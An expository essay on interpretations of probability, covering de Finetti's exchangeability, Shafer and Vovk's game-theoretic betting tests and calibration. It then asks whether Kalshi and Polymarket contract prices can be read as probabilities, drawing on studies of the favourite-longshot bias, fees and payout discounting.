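This is Laplace's rule of succession, which Zabell (1989) derives by calculus. Seven successes in ten give 8/12, or 66.7%, and 700 in 1,000 give 701/1,002, or 69.96%.

The next table compares this person with someone who began almost sure that the coin was fair, as if they had already seen 50 heads and 50 tails.

| Heads so far | Price for the next head, even prior | Price for the next head, nearly sure the coin is fair |
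|---|---|---|
| No tosses yet | 50.0p | 50.0p |
| 7 in 10 | 66.7p | 51.8p |
| 700 in 1,000 | 69.96p | 68.2p |
| 7,000 in 10,000 | 70.0p | 69.8p |

The two prices differ considerably after ten tosses, but after 10,000 they are within a fraction of a penny of each other and close to the observed frequency. In a preface quoted in Bayesian Spectacles' *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part IV)*, de Finetti described the theorem as a bridge between his approach and the older statistical one.

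However, the prices won't always move to the observed frequency. Lewis's doubtful person allows for only three possible chances. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, they would be practically certain that the chance was 80%, because it fits the results best, and would price heads at 80p instead of 70p. The series also has to be endless, or at least very long. The colours of cards dealt from a shuffled pack are exchangeable, but if seven of the first ten cards are red, only 19 of the remaining 42 are, so the price for red should fall to 45p, away from the observed 70%.

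The most important condition is that the order really doesn't matter. Suppose 100 tosses simply alternate between heads and tails. Someone with an even prior who still treats the series as exchangeable will price a £1 bet on heads at 51/102, or 50p. That price matches the observed frequency, but this person will lose about 50p on every toss to anyone who has noticed the pattern. Serafino (2016), in *On the de Finetti's representation theorem*, connects the theorem with the problem of how past observations can justify predictions. The theorem doesn't solve that problem, because anyone who judges a series exchangeable has already assumed that future tosses are like past ones.

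### Betting against the forecaster

The French mathematician Jean Ville took a different approach in 1939, which Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk have since developed. *A Betting Interpretation for Probabilities and Dempster-Shafer Degrees of Belief* (Shafer, 2018) describes it as a game. A forecaster names a price for a £1 ticket on each of a series of events. Before each result, a sceptic can buy or sell any number of tickets at that price. The sceptic starts with £1 and may never risk more than they have. If the prices are good, no strategy should multiply the sceptic's money by a large factor.

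Suppose that on every toss the forecaster prices heads at 50p and the sceptic stakes a fifth of their money on heads. Each head multiplies the sceptic's money by 1.2 and each tail multiplies it by 0.8.

| Heads in 100 tosses | What the sceptic's £1 becomes |
|---|---|
| 50 | 13p |
| 55 | 99p |
| 60 | £7.49 |
| 70 | £432 |

If the coin keeps landing heads 60% of the time, the sceptic will have more than £550 million after 1,000 tosses. So the forecaster's price can't stay at 50p while the frequency stays at 60% unless somebody can become enormously rich.

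The factors 1.2 and 0.8 are 0.6/0.5 and 0.4/0.5. The sceptic's final sum is therefore the likelihood ratio from Bayes' rule for a 60% chance of heads against the forecaster's 50%. Shafer shows that every strategy of this kind amounts to betting on a rival theory, and that the final sum measures how strongly the results favour that theory.

Vovk (2023) suggests in *Logic of subjective probability* that the sum be read on a scale the statistician Harold Jeffreys used for Bayes factors. If the sceptic multiplies the starting money by less than about 3.2, the result is hardly worth mentioning. A factor between 3.2 and 10 is substantial evidence against the forecaster, and a factor above 100 is decisive. The sceptic's £7.49 is therefore substantial evidence. If the forecaster's prices are the true chances, the probability that the sceptic's money ever reaches 100 times the starting sum is at most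 1%.

The sceptic doesn't need to guess in advance whether the prices are too high or too low. In Vovk's proof, the sceptic bets on a series of *N* events and keeps a running total, which is the number of events that have happened minus the sum of the prices so far. Before each event they buy 2/*N* tickets for every unit of this total, or sell if it is negative. The sceptic never goes into debt, and by the end £1 has become at least *N* × *d*² pounds, where *d* is the gap between the share of events that happened and the average price. Over a million events, a gap of two percentage points turns £1 into at least £400.

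This argument assumes much less than the others. The events don't have to be independent, alike or exchangeable, the prices can be different every time, and we don't have to assume that chances exist. Vovk also proves in *Prequential probability* (2009) that, for events that either happen or don't, this way of testing forecasts is equivalent to the standard one, which rejects forecasts when something happens that they gave an extremely low probability.

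Shafer (2023), in *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis*, lists rules the sceptic has to follow for the result to count as evidence. The sceptic can't bring in more money after losing, has to report the final sum instead of the highest one along the way, and has to add up the results of all the strategies tried instead of choosing the best. Physicists can bet against theories in the same way. Nomura, Yamagata and Fujiwara (2026), in *A game-theoretic probability approach to loopholes in CHSH experiments*, study a quantum experiment on pairs of particles as a betting game. They prove that particle responses fixed in advance couldn't both match the quantum frequencies and be unrelated to the experimenters' choices of what to measure, because a bettor's money would then grow without limit.

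The same method limits how far two good forecasters can disagree. Suppose the stable hand and the visitor to Newcastle price one horse in each of 150 races, and the stable hand always says 30p and the visitor 10p. A sceptic can bet against each of them separately, as though the true probability were a particular compromise between the two prices. By a theorem that Vovk calls Jeffreys's law, the sceptic will end up multiplying their money by at least 155 against one or the other, whichever horses win. So the two can't both keep succeeding, even though each one's prices are coherent.

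### Why calibration is not enough

Forecasters are calibrated if their stated probabilities match the frequencies, so that about 30% of the events they call 30% likely happen. The match is rarely exact. Among 100 events that each have a 30% chance, the share that happens will typically differ from 30% by four or five percentage points.

The earlier forecaster, who says "30%" every day in a place where it rains on 30% of days, is therefore calibrated. A second forecaster looks at the sky, and 100 days might turn out as follows.

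| | Days | Days with rain | First forecaster's price | Second forecaster's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sky looks threatening | 20 | 18 | 30p | 90p |
| The sky looks clear | 80 | 12 | 30p | 15p |

Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated. But if they trade one £1 ticket a day at the first forecaster's price, the second will buy on the 20 threatening days, paying £6 and collecting £18, and sell on the 80 clear days, receiving £24 and paying out £12. The first forecaster loses £24 in total, even though 30p was exactly the frequency of rain. Their average Brier penalties also differ, at 0.21 for the first forecaster and 0.12 for the second.

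In the arithmetic at the start of this section, the buyer took every ticket. When buyers can choose, a price is safe only if it matches the frequency in every group of cases they can pick out beforehand. Von Mises's axiom of randomness is a similar requirement for sequences of results. The second forecaster would also lose money to someone with weather satellite data, so whether a price is fair depends on what the people trading at it can know.

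A forecaster can even pass a particular test without knowing anything about the weather. Suppose the sceptic announces how many tickets they will buy or sell at each possible price, and this number changes smoothly with the price. If the sceptic would buy at low prices and sell at high ones, the forecaster can name a price in between at which the sceptic would do neither. If the sceptic would buy at any price, the forecaster can name £1, and the sceptic can't make a profit because the ticket never pays more. Shafer and Vovk call this defensive forecasting and use it to make predictions, but it also means that passing a test against one known betting strategy is weak evidence of skill.

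### One-off events and disputed classes

None of these arguments determines the price of a ticket on Harbour Light. Ramsey's would need a class of similar occasions, and Lewis's would need the race to have a definite, discoverable chance.

With de Finetti's approach, you have to decide which earlier races are exchangeable with Saturday's. Suppose Harbour Light has won two of her last ten races, including one of the three over this distance. With an even prior, the ten races give a price of 3/12, or 25p, and the three give 2/5, or 40p. The even prior is doubtful, since most horses win much less than half their races. Deciding which races to treat as alike is the same problem as choosing a reference class under the frequency reading, and de Finetti would leave it to each person's judgement.

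Betting against the forecaster works better, because it can combine unrelated events. A single race still provides little evidence. A sceptic who puts £1 into tickets on Harbour Light at 20p will have £5 if she wins, and one who bets £1 against her at the same price will have £1.25 if she loses. But a sceptic can also bet on elections, football matches and the weather at the forecaster's prices, and the results of several hundred such bets may be decisive.

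Even then, the evidence is about the forecaster, not any individual price. If somebody prices 500 unrelated events at 20p and 100 of them happen, they have done well overall. But the fair price might have been 5p for one of those events and 35p for another, and we can't tell which from the count.

### One concept or two?

Philosophers disagree about whether "probability" has one basic meaning. Gini and von Mises thought it refers to frequencies, so a person's betting price is at best an estimate of a frequency. De Finetti held that the only probabilities are people's degrees of belief. In *Chance and Necessity*, Spohn reinterprets de Finetti's position so that talk of chance still makes sense, but as talk about something we project onto the world.

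Lewis thought science needs two concepts of probability, degree of belief and chance. He credited Rudolf Carnap with recognizing two legitimate concepts in 1945, although Carnap's were degree of confirmation and long-run frequency. A physicist can be more or less confident that a tritium atom has a certain chance of decaying within a year. That confidence is a belief about the atom, whose chance of decaying doesn't depend on what anybody thinks.

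Suppose you know that a coin has either two heads or two tails, but have no idea which. Your fair price for a bet that pays £1 on heads is 50p, yet you are certain that the frequency of heads will be either 0% or 100%. This illustrates the case for two concepts of probability, because someone who says the probability of heads is 50% and someone who says it is 0 or 1 seem to be right about different things.

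De Finetti's followers reasonably reply that prices alone can distinguish the trick coin from a fair one. A ticket on heads is worth 50p for both, but a ticket on two heads in a row is worth 50p for the trick coin and 25p for the fair one. If you include bets on several tosses, you can describe everything you believe about the coin without mentioning chances.

The reply is less convincing about mistakes. Someone who is sure that tritium never decays can have coherent prices, and on de Finetti's view no fact about a tritium atom makes those prices wrong. Most scientists would call them wrong even if everyone shared them. For atoms, dice and genes, it therefore seems more natural to treat chance and price as separate concepts. For a horse race, where nobody can say what the chance is or how to measure it, only the price has a clear meaning.

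Vovk's position is somewhere between these. He starts with prices and derives the frequency reading from them, since a sceptic will make money betting against prices that frequencies contradict. But he also thinks that probabilities come close to being objective when they follow from a clearly stated rule and have survived serious attempts to bet against them. One of his examples is the inheritance of red-green colour-blindness. If the mother is a carrier and the father is unaffected, the rule gives a son a 1/2 probability of being colour-blind and a daughter a probability of 0. He does not extend this to the opinions of individuals, however good their record, because a person's forecasts can suddenly get worse for all kinds of reasons.

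## Can the price on a prediction market be read as a probability?

Vovk's forecaster names a price, and a sceptic may bet against it. Traders on a prediction market do both, posting prices and betting against the prices that others post. The two largest prediction markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, had together handled more than $150 billion of trades by April 2026, according to Moshrefi's *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026). Like the £1 ticket, a Yes contract on these markets pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A No contract pays $1 if the event doesn't happen.

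The 30c price of a Yes contract seems to fit both readings of probability. It is a betting price, and because the exchange records every result, anyone can check whether contracts bought at 30c win about 30% of the time. Kalshi displays its prices as percentages, and newspapers often report them as chances. But de Finetti's fair price is the one at which a single person would be equally willing to buy or sell, whereas a market price comes from a trade between two people who usually each think the other has the worse side of the bet.

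### Two prices for one event

Bürgi and colleagues describe a Kalshi market on American inflation. On 7 May 2025, six days before the government published the April figure, a Yes contract cost 32c and would pay $1 if consumer prices had risen by more than 0.3% in April. A No contract cost 72c and would pay $1 if they had risen by 0.3% or less. The two together cost $1.04 and were certain to pay $1.

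Buying No for 72c amounts to selling Yes for 28c. Traders could therefore buy Yes at 32c and in effect sell it at 28c, so the market's probability was somewhere from 28% to 32%. Some theorists use a pair of prices like this to represent a vague opinion, but these two prices came from different people, and each of them may have had a precise opinion.

The gap exists because a Kalshi trader can either accept somebody else's offer, which makes them a "taker", or post an offer and wait, which makes them a "maker". A maker who thought 32c too much for Yes could have offered 30c, which other traders would have seen as a chance to buy No for 70c. The maker would have paid less than a taker, but only if somebody accepted.

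Kalshi's website showed 28%, the price of the last trade. If the last taker had bought Yes instead of No, it would have shown 32%, even if nobody's opinion had changed. A buyer could get only $33.60 worth of Yes at 32c, the best price on offer, and had to pay 33c for any more.

Fees widen the range. In the period that Bürgi and colleagues studied, takers paid 7% of *P*(1 − *P*) dollars per contract, where *P* is the price in dollars, or about 1.5c on Yes at 32c and 1.4c on No at 72c. With the fee included, a buyer of Yes broke even if the chance of inflation above 0.3% was 33.5%, and a buyer of No broke even if it was 26.6%. Anyone whose estimate lay between these two figures had no reason to accept either offer.

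Kalshi lists inflation contracts at several thresholds, and subtracting one price from the next gives the chance of a particular figure. Suppose "above 0.2%" costs 65c and "above 0.3%" costs 30c. Since the government publishes the figure to one decimal place, the prices imply a 35% chance of exactly 0.3%. This estimate is rougher than either price because the errors in the two prices can add up. Sometimes an out-of-date price makes the higher threshold cost more than the lower one, which implies a negative probability. Angelini (2026), in *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs*, set these negative values to zero and rescaled the rest. His average forecasts from these prices had a typical error of 0.17 percentage points for monthly inflation, about half the error from simply repeating the previous month's figure.

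### Does the price equal the traders' average belief?

Even if we ignore the fees and the gap, a Yes price of 30c doesn't imply that traders on average put the chance at 30%, as the economist Charles Manski showed in 2006. In his model, which Bürgi and colleagues summarise, traders care only about their average winnings, and each puts all their money on the side that looks better. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose they all have the same amount.

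Each Yes contract needs a matching No contract, and the buyers of the two pay 30c and 70c towards the dollar. So 30% of the money must be on Yes, which means that 30% of the traders think the chance is above 30% and the other 70% think it is below. The price reveals nothing else about their beliefs. If the Yes buyers all put the chance barely above 30% and the No buyers think the event impossible, the average belief is 0.3 × 30%, or 9%. If the Yes buyers are certain and the No buyers put the chance just under 30%, the average is 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 30%, or 51%. In general, a price *p* fits any average belief from

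*p*² to 2*p* − *p*².

Few people would put everything they had on one inflation figure. Steven Gjerstad in 2004, and Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz in 2006, assumed instead that traders have logarithmic utility, like the person who would pay only £382 for an even chance of £1,000. Such a trader bets more the further their belief is from the price. With wealth *w* and a belief *q*, they buy

*w*(*q* − *p*) / (*p*(1 − *p*))

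A trader's demand is positive if they buy Yes contracts and negative if they buy No. Purchases of Yes and No must match, so if all traders have the same wealth, the differences between each trader's believed probability *q* and the price *p* must add up to zero. The price then equals the average belief. Bürgi and colleagues state this result for symmetrically distributed beliefs, but with equal wealth the algebra works without that condition.

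If three traders with $100 each put the chance of an event at 10%, 20% and 60%, their average estimate is 30%. With logarithmic utility, the price is 30c, and the third trader buys about 143 Yes contracts from the other two. If all three stake everything, the price is 33.3c. If the third trader becomes 99% sure, the average rises to 43%. The price then rises to 43c with logarithmic utility, but it stays at 33.3c if all three stake everything, because the third trader was already betting all they had.

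Economists commonly use utility functions in which a person's attitude to risking a given share of their wealth doesn't depend on how rich they are. Xue-Zhong He and Nicolas Treich showed in 2017 that, among these functions, only the logarithmic one makes the price equal the average belief. There is no reason to expect all traders to have logarithmic utility, and real traders also differ in wealth, so a rich trader's opinion affects the price more. A price of 30c is therefore reasonable evidence that traders think the event unlikely, but weak evidence that their average estimate is 30% rather than 25% or 35%.

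### How often do cheap contracts win?

Even if the price equaled the average belief, the traders might be wrong. Bürgi and colleagues checked Kalshi's prices against results from 2021 to April 2025. They took the last price of each of 46,282 contracts and, where they could, the prices at 24-hour intervals for up to ten days before. Counting both the Yes and No sides, they had 313,972 prices.

The prices were informative. Contracts at higher prices won more often, and the average error fell as the closing time approached. But cheap contracts won less often than their prices implied, and buyers of contracts at 10c or less lost over 60% of their money. Buyers of contracts above 50c made a small profit on average. So the favourite-longshot bias also occurred in this market, which has no bookmaker.

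Bürgi and colleagues give the example of a 5c contract that wins 3% of the time and so loses 40% of the money staked on it, on average, while a 95c contract that wins 98% of the time earns 3.1%. Both prices are only two or three percentage points away from the win rate. They also fitted a straight line to the results, which can serve as a rough correction. The estimated win rates for Yes contracts on that line are about 3.4% at 5c, 50% at 50c, and 96.5% at 95c.

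Takers lost an average of 31% per contract, compared with 10% for makers. Bürgi and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which people with more extreme beliefs accept existing offers instead of waiting for a better price. Disagreement alone would not make both groups lose money on cheap contracts, so the model also assumes that traders slightly overestimate small chances.

A much larger study reached a more favourable conclusion. Its preprint, *The knowability of the future*, covers about one million resolved questions on four platforms, and Tabarrok (2026) quotes the published version in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*. Events with a forecast of *p*% happened about *p*% of the time, although the researchers found systematic errors in some important areas. This is compatible with the Kalshi results, because a 5c contract that wins 3% of the time is close to the line of perfect calibration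 on a chart that runs from 0% to 100%. Decker (2026) argues in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* that calibration is a weak test.

Kalshi's own researchers used the Brier score instead, on which a perfect forecast scores 0 and always saying 50% scores 0.25. On 6 August, *Kalshi banks on its predictions' accuracy* (Hoffman, 2026) reported their study of 2.3 million bets. The average score was 0.02 just before a market closed and about 0.09 three months earlier. Prices were most accurate for elections and economic figures, and less accurate for sports and for bets on which words Donald Trump would say. Later that month, *Event contract data used as probability gauge, Kalshi study finds* (Srinivasan, 2026) described a study of 2.24 million resolved markets, probably the same one, in which prices behaved more like probabilities as events approached.

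A score of 0.02 is less impressive than it sounds, because it partly reflects how many questions were nearly settled. Two-thirds of the prices that Bürgi and colleagues collected were at most 10c or at least 90c. If every contract cost 2c and exactly 2% of them won, the average score would be 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.02. The low score is therefore little help in judging whether a 5c price should have been 3c.

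### Subject and timing

Averages over all contracts can hide errors in opposite directions. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analysed 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket, grouping them by subject and by the time left before the market closed. For each group, Le estimated a slope, the number by which to multiply the log-odds of the price to match the results. A slope of 1 means that no adjustment is needed, a slope above 1 means that prices are too close to 50%, and a slope below 1 means that they are too extreme.

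The next table applies some of Le's slopes for Kalshi to a 70c price. The figures are approximate because they leave out a second correction, for a general tilt towards Yes or No.

| Subject | Under an hour left | One to two days | A week to a month | Over a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 76% | 78% | 83% | 81% |
| Sports | 72% | 71% | 74% | 81% |
| Weather | 64% | 69% | 73% | 76% |

Political favourites won considerably more often than their prices implied, while weather favourites in the last hours won less often. A separate estimate that doesn't assume a constant slope shows the same pattern, with a 75c price corresponding to an 89% chance in politics and 69% in weather. The political pattern also appeared on Polymarket. Prices in large political trades on Kalshi were skewed even further towards 50% than in small ones, but this result was not robust on Polymarket. Le estimates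 that roughly half of the variation in the slopes is noise, so the individual figures in the table are less reliable than the overall difference between politics and weather.

Bürgi and colleagues found that politics was among the subjects with the weakest bias, which seems to contradict Le, but the two samples are quite different. Le left out prices below 5c and above 95c, included trades made months in advance, and gave more weight to heavily traded contracts. Bürgi and colleagues included the extreme prices, looked only at the last ten days, and counted one price per contract per day. Their estimate for politics was also very imprecise, so it doesn't rule out a large bias.

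In *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature*, Crosier (2026) turned Kalshi's prices for seven American cities into temperature forecasts, and their typical error was about 10% smaller than that of the best public forecast. This result and Le's weather result can both be right, because Crosier tested the centre of the range of temperatures, while Le tested the probabilities of particular outcomes. Traders could be right on average that tomorrow's high will be 84°F and still be too confident that it won't reach 88°F.

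Moshrefi looked more closely at the end of a contract's life, using 23 million trades on which team would win a basketball, baseball or ice hockey game. Prices matched the results well from four hours to half an hour before the end of a game, but not in the last ten minutes, when ice hockey teams priced at 40c or less almost never won.

Moshrefi suggests that people with losing bets pay too much to insure themselves. The distortion may also arise because the "last ten minutes" are known only in hindsight. If a hockey team that is one goal behind scores near the end, the game usually goes to overtime, so the time when the team was behind is no longer in the last ten minutes. Counting back from the end of the game thus excludes many comebacks that traders had reasonably allowed for. This would also explain why the distortion was largest in hockey and smallest in basketball, where ties at the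 end are rarer. Le found only a slight bias in sports in the last hour, perhaps because the effect is weaker over a longer period.

### Yes, No and play money

Yang (2026), in *Are Prediction Market Prices Probabilities?*, compared 290,730 contracts on six platforms and found that unlikely events were overpriced on the platforms that use real money. By Yang's formula, an event with a 10% chance trades at about 13.5c. On Manifold, which uses play money, unlikely events were underpriced. Real stakes may cause the bias, but Yang points out that the platforms also differ in their users, subjects and trading systems.

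According to Yang, the error disappears in contracts with more than $10,000 of trading, but Bürgi and colleagues found a bias at every level of volume. Yang's formula also puts the price of every Yes contract above the event's probability, so that an event with a 90% chance trades at about 93c. Bürgi and colleagues, however, found that Kalshi contracts at such prices won more often than their prices implied.

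Both differences may come from the formula, which has a single number for the error that shifts all prices in the same direction. If longshots are overpriced and favourites underpriced, the two errors can cancel, leaving that number close to zero despite the bias. Yang's number is therefore a better measure of whether people overpay for Yes than of the favourite-longshot bias.

Other evidence suggests that people like buying Yes. Edelstein (2026), in *Better To Bet On ‘No’ In Order To Win Money At Kalshi*, reports a study by Robert Bartlett and Maureen O'Hara of 41.6 million Kalshi trades. In markets about what a particular person or company would do, traders bought Yes about 61% of the time, and Yes won about 32% of the time. These figures don't show that the buyers overpaid, because Yes would have been a bargain if its average price had been 25c.

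### Combined bets

Kalshi also sells parlays, the American name for accumulators. Moshrefi compared the prices of 12,639 parlays that combined bets on separate games with the product of their parts' prices, using only parts from the period in which single-game prices were accurate. Parlays with two to four parts sold for almost exactly the product. The typical price was 7% above the product with eight parts and 22% above it with ten, though few people bought parlays that long.

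Parlays at 30c won only about 24% of the time, and those at 40c about 30%. This shortfall is larger than expected from the markup on short parlays. The sample covers only 15 days, and many parlays must have included the same games, so a few upsets could have affected hundreds of them. The markup on long parlays is the more reliable result, because it comes from comparing prices with each other and doesn't depend on who won.

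### Why a near-certain contract can cost 96c

In 2025 Polymarket had a market on whether Jesus Christ would return that year. For months, the No contract traded at about 96c, which implies a 4% chance of the Second Coming if read as a probability. Someone who put $1,000 into No at that price would make about 4.2%, but couldn't use the money for most of a year. Gebele and Matthes (2026) suggest in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* that even a trader who was certain of the result might want that return for waiting.

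Gebele and Matthes write the price as

price = belief × discount,

where the discount is the present value of a dollar that arrives when the market settles. If traders want 4% a year, a certain dollar is worth 96.2c a year ahead and 98.1c six months ahead. Dividing 96c by 96.2c gives a belief of 99.8%.

The formula can't apply to both Yes and No contracts, because Polymarket lets traders exchange one of each for a dollar, so the two prices have to add up to about $1. If No costs 96c because traders have to wait for payment, Yes costs about 4c, however unlikely the event is. Delayed payment therefore makes favourites look too cheap and longshots look too expensive, even if nobody misjudges the chances.

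To estimate the discount, Gebele and Matthes used Polymarket contracts that stayed at 90c or more for at least a week and didn't later fall sharply. The required return averaged 3% to 7% a year, depending on the calculation. Near-certain contracts won more often than their prices implied, and the gap grew with the time left to settlement. Allowing for the discount removed 48% to 88% of that growth. The 88% figure is probably too high, because traders may have had real doubts about some of these contracts, and the method counts that doubt as part of the discount.

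The cost of tying up money in a contract also depends on the platform's rules. Kalshi pays traders interest on that money, and its near-certain contracts stayed closer to $1 than Polymarket's. Polymarket later began paying 4% a year on some long-running positions.

The wait for payout can't explain all of the bias in prices. At 4% a year, a ten-day wait costs about 0.1c on the dollar, far too little to account for the heavy losses on cheap Kalshi contracts in their last ten days. It also can't explain why a political contract with an 83% chance of paying out would trade at 70c with less than a month to run. Waiting better explains Lionel Page and Robert Clemen's 2013 finding that InTrade prices were biased long before closing but not shortly before it, and they too suggested discounting as the reason.

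### Upsets and rival forecasts

In August 2026 traders gave a candidate named Hong about a 95% chance of winning a primary election in Wisconsin, and she lost. Fortune (2026) reports that Kalshi's co-founder, Luana Lopes Lara, replied that "5% is not 0%". She was right that one result is little evidence against a price. People also noticed this market because of the upset, and if the prices are accurate, about five in every hundred candidates priced at 95 cents should lose.

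Good results need the same caution. Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026) studied Kalshi's forecasts of the American economy and, according to Axios' *Kalshi prediction market data earns vote of confidence in Fed paper* (2026), found that Kalshi had a "perfect forecast record" on interest-rate decisions the day before each meeting, meaning the favourite always won. If the favourites had cost 80c, a perfect record over many meetings would show that the prices were too low.

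Comparing market prices with other forecasts is often more useful. Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* analysis of the November 2026 congressional elections, which found that prediction markets did no better than forecasts based on polls and other indicators for most of the campaign. The markets did better close to election day, when the polls were out of date.

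Prices for the same event can also differ between platforms. Joshua Clinton, who studied the markets for the 2024 elections, told DL News that similar contracts, including those on who would win the presidency, had consistently different prices, and that their daily price changes were largely unrelated. Kalshi replied that the proper test is calibration, and that it does very well on that test. But two different prices for the same event can't both be its probability, and a platform's good overall record doesn't show which one to believe.

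### How to read a price

If a website gives an event a 92% chance, the two prices at which you could trade now are a better starting point than the price of the last trade. If Yes costs 93c and No costs 9c, the range is 91% to 93%. The amount available at those prices also matters, because an offer of only a few dollars can move the displayed percentage.

At the rates Bürgi and colleagues describe, fees are about half a cent on each side, which widens the range to roughly 90% to 93.5%. The fee in cents is largest near 50c, at 1.75c per contract.

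The price also reflects the wait until the contract pays out. If traders could earn 4% a year elsewhere, dividing the 92c midpoint by 0.981 corrects for the wait and gives 93.8%. This correction should be smaller on a platform that pays interest on the stake, and it is negligible for a market that closes next week. For a contract near 50c, the discount affects both sides, so there is no clear reason to move the estimate either way.

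Prices near 0 or 100 are unreliable as probabilities. On the line that Bürgi and colleagues fitted, Yes contracts at 92c won about 93.4% of the time. If the contract is political, Le's slope for markets more than a month from closing gives nearly 99%. Adding these corrections together would count part of the same gap twice. Le's slope, for example, already includes any effect of waiting. A sensible estimate is between 92% and 99%, and the lower part of that range is more plausible if the subject is not politics.

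The same steps apply to a longshot, with the corrections reversed. If the website shows 8%, the chance is probably lower, perhaps much lower. A price of 1c or 2c shows little more than that the event is very unlikely. Kalshi contracts can't cost less than 1c, so a one-in-10,000 event may have the same price as a one-in-100 event.
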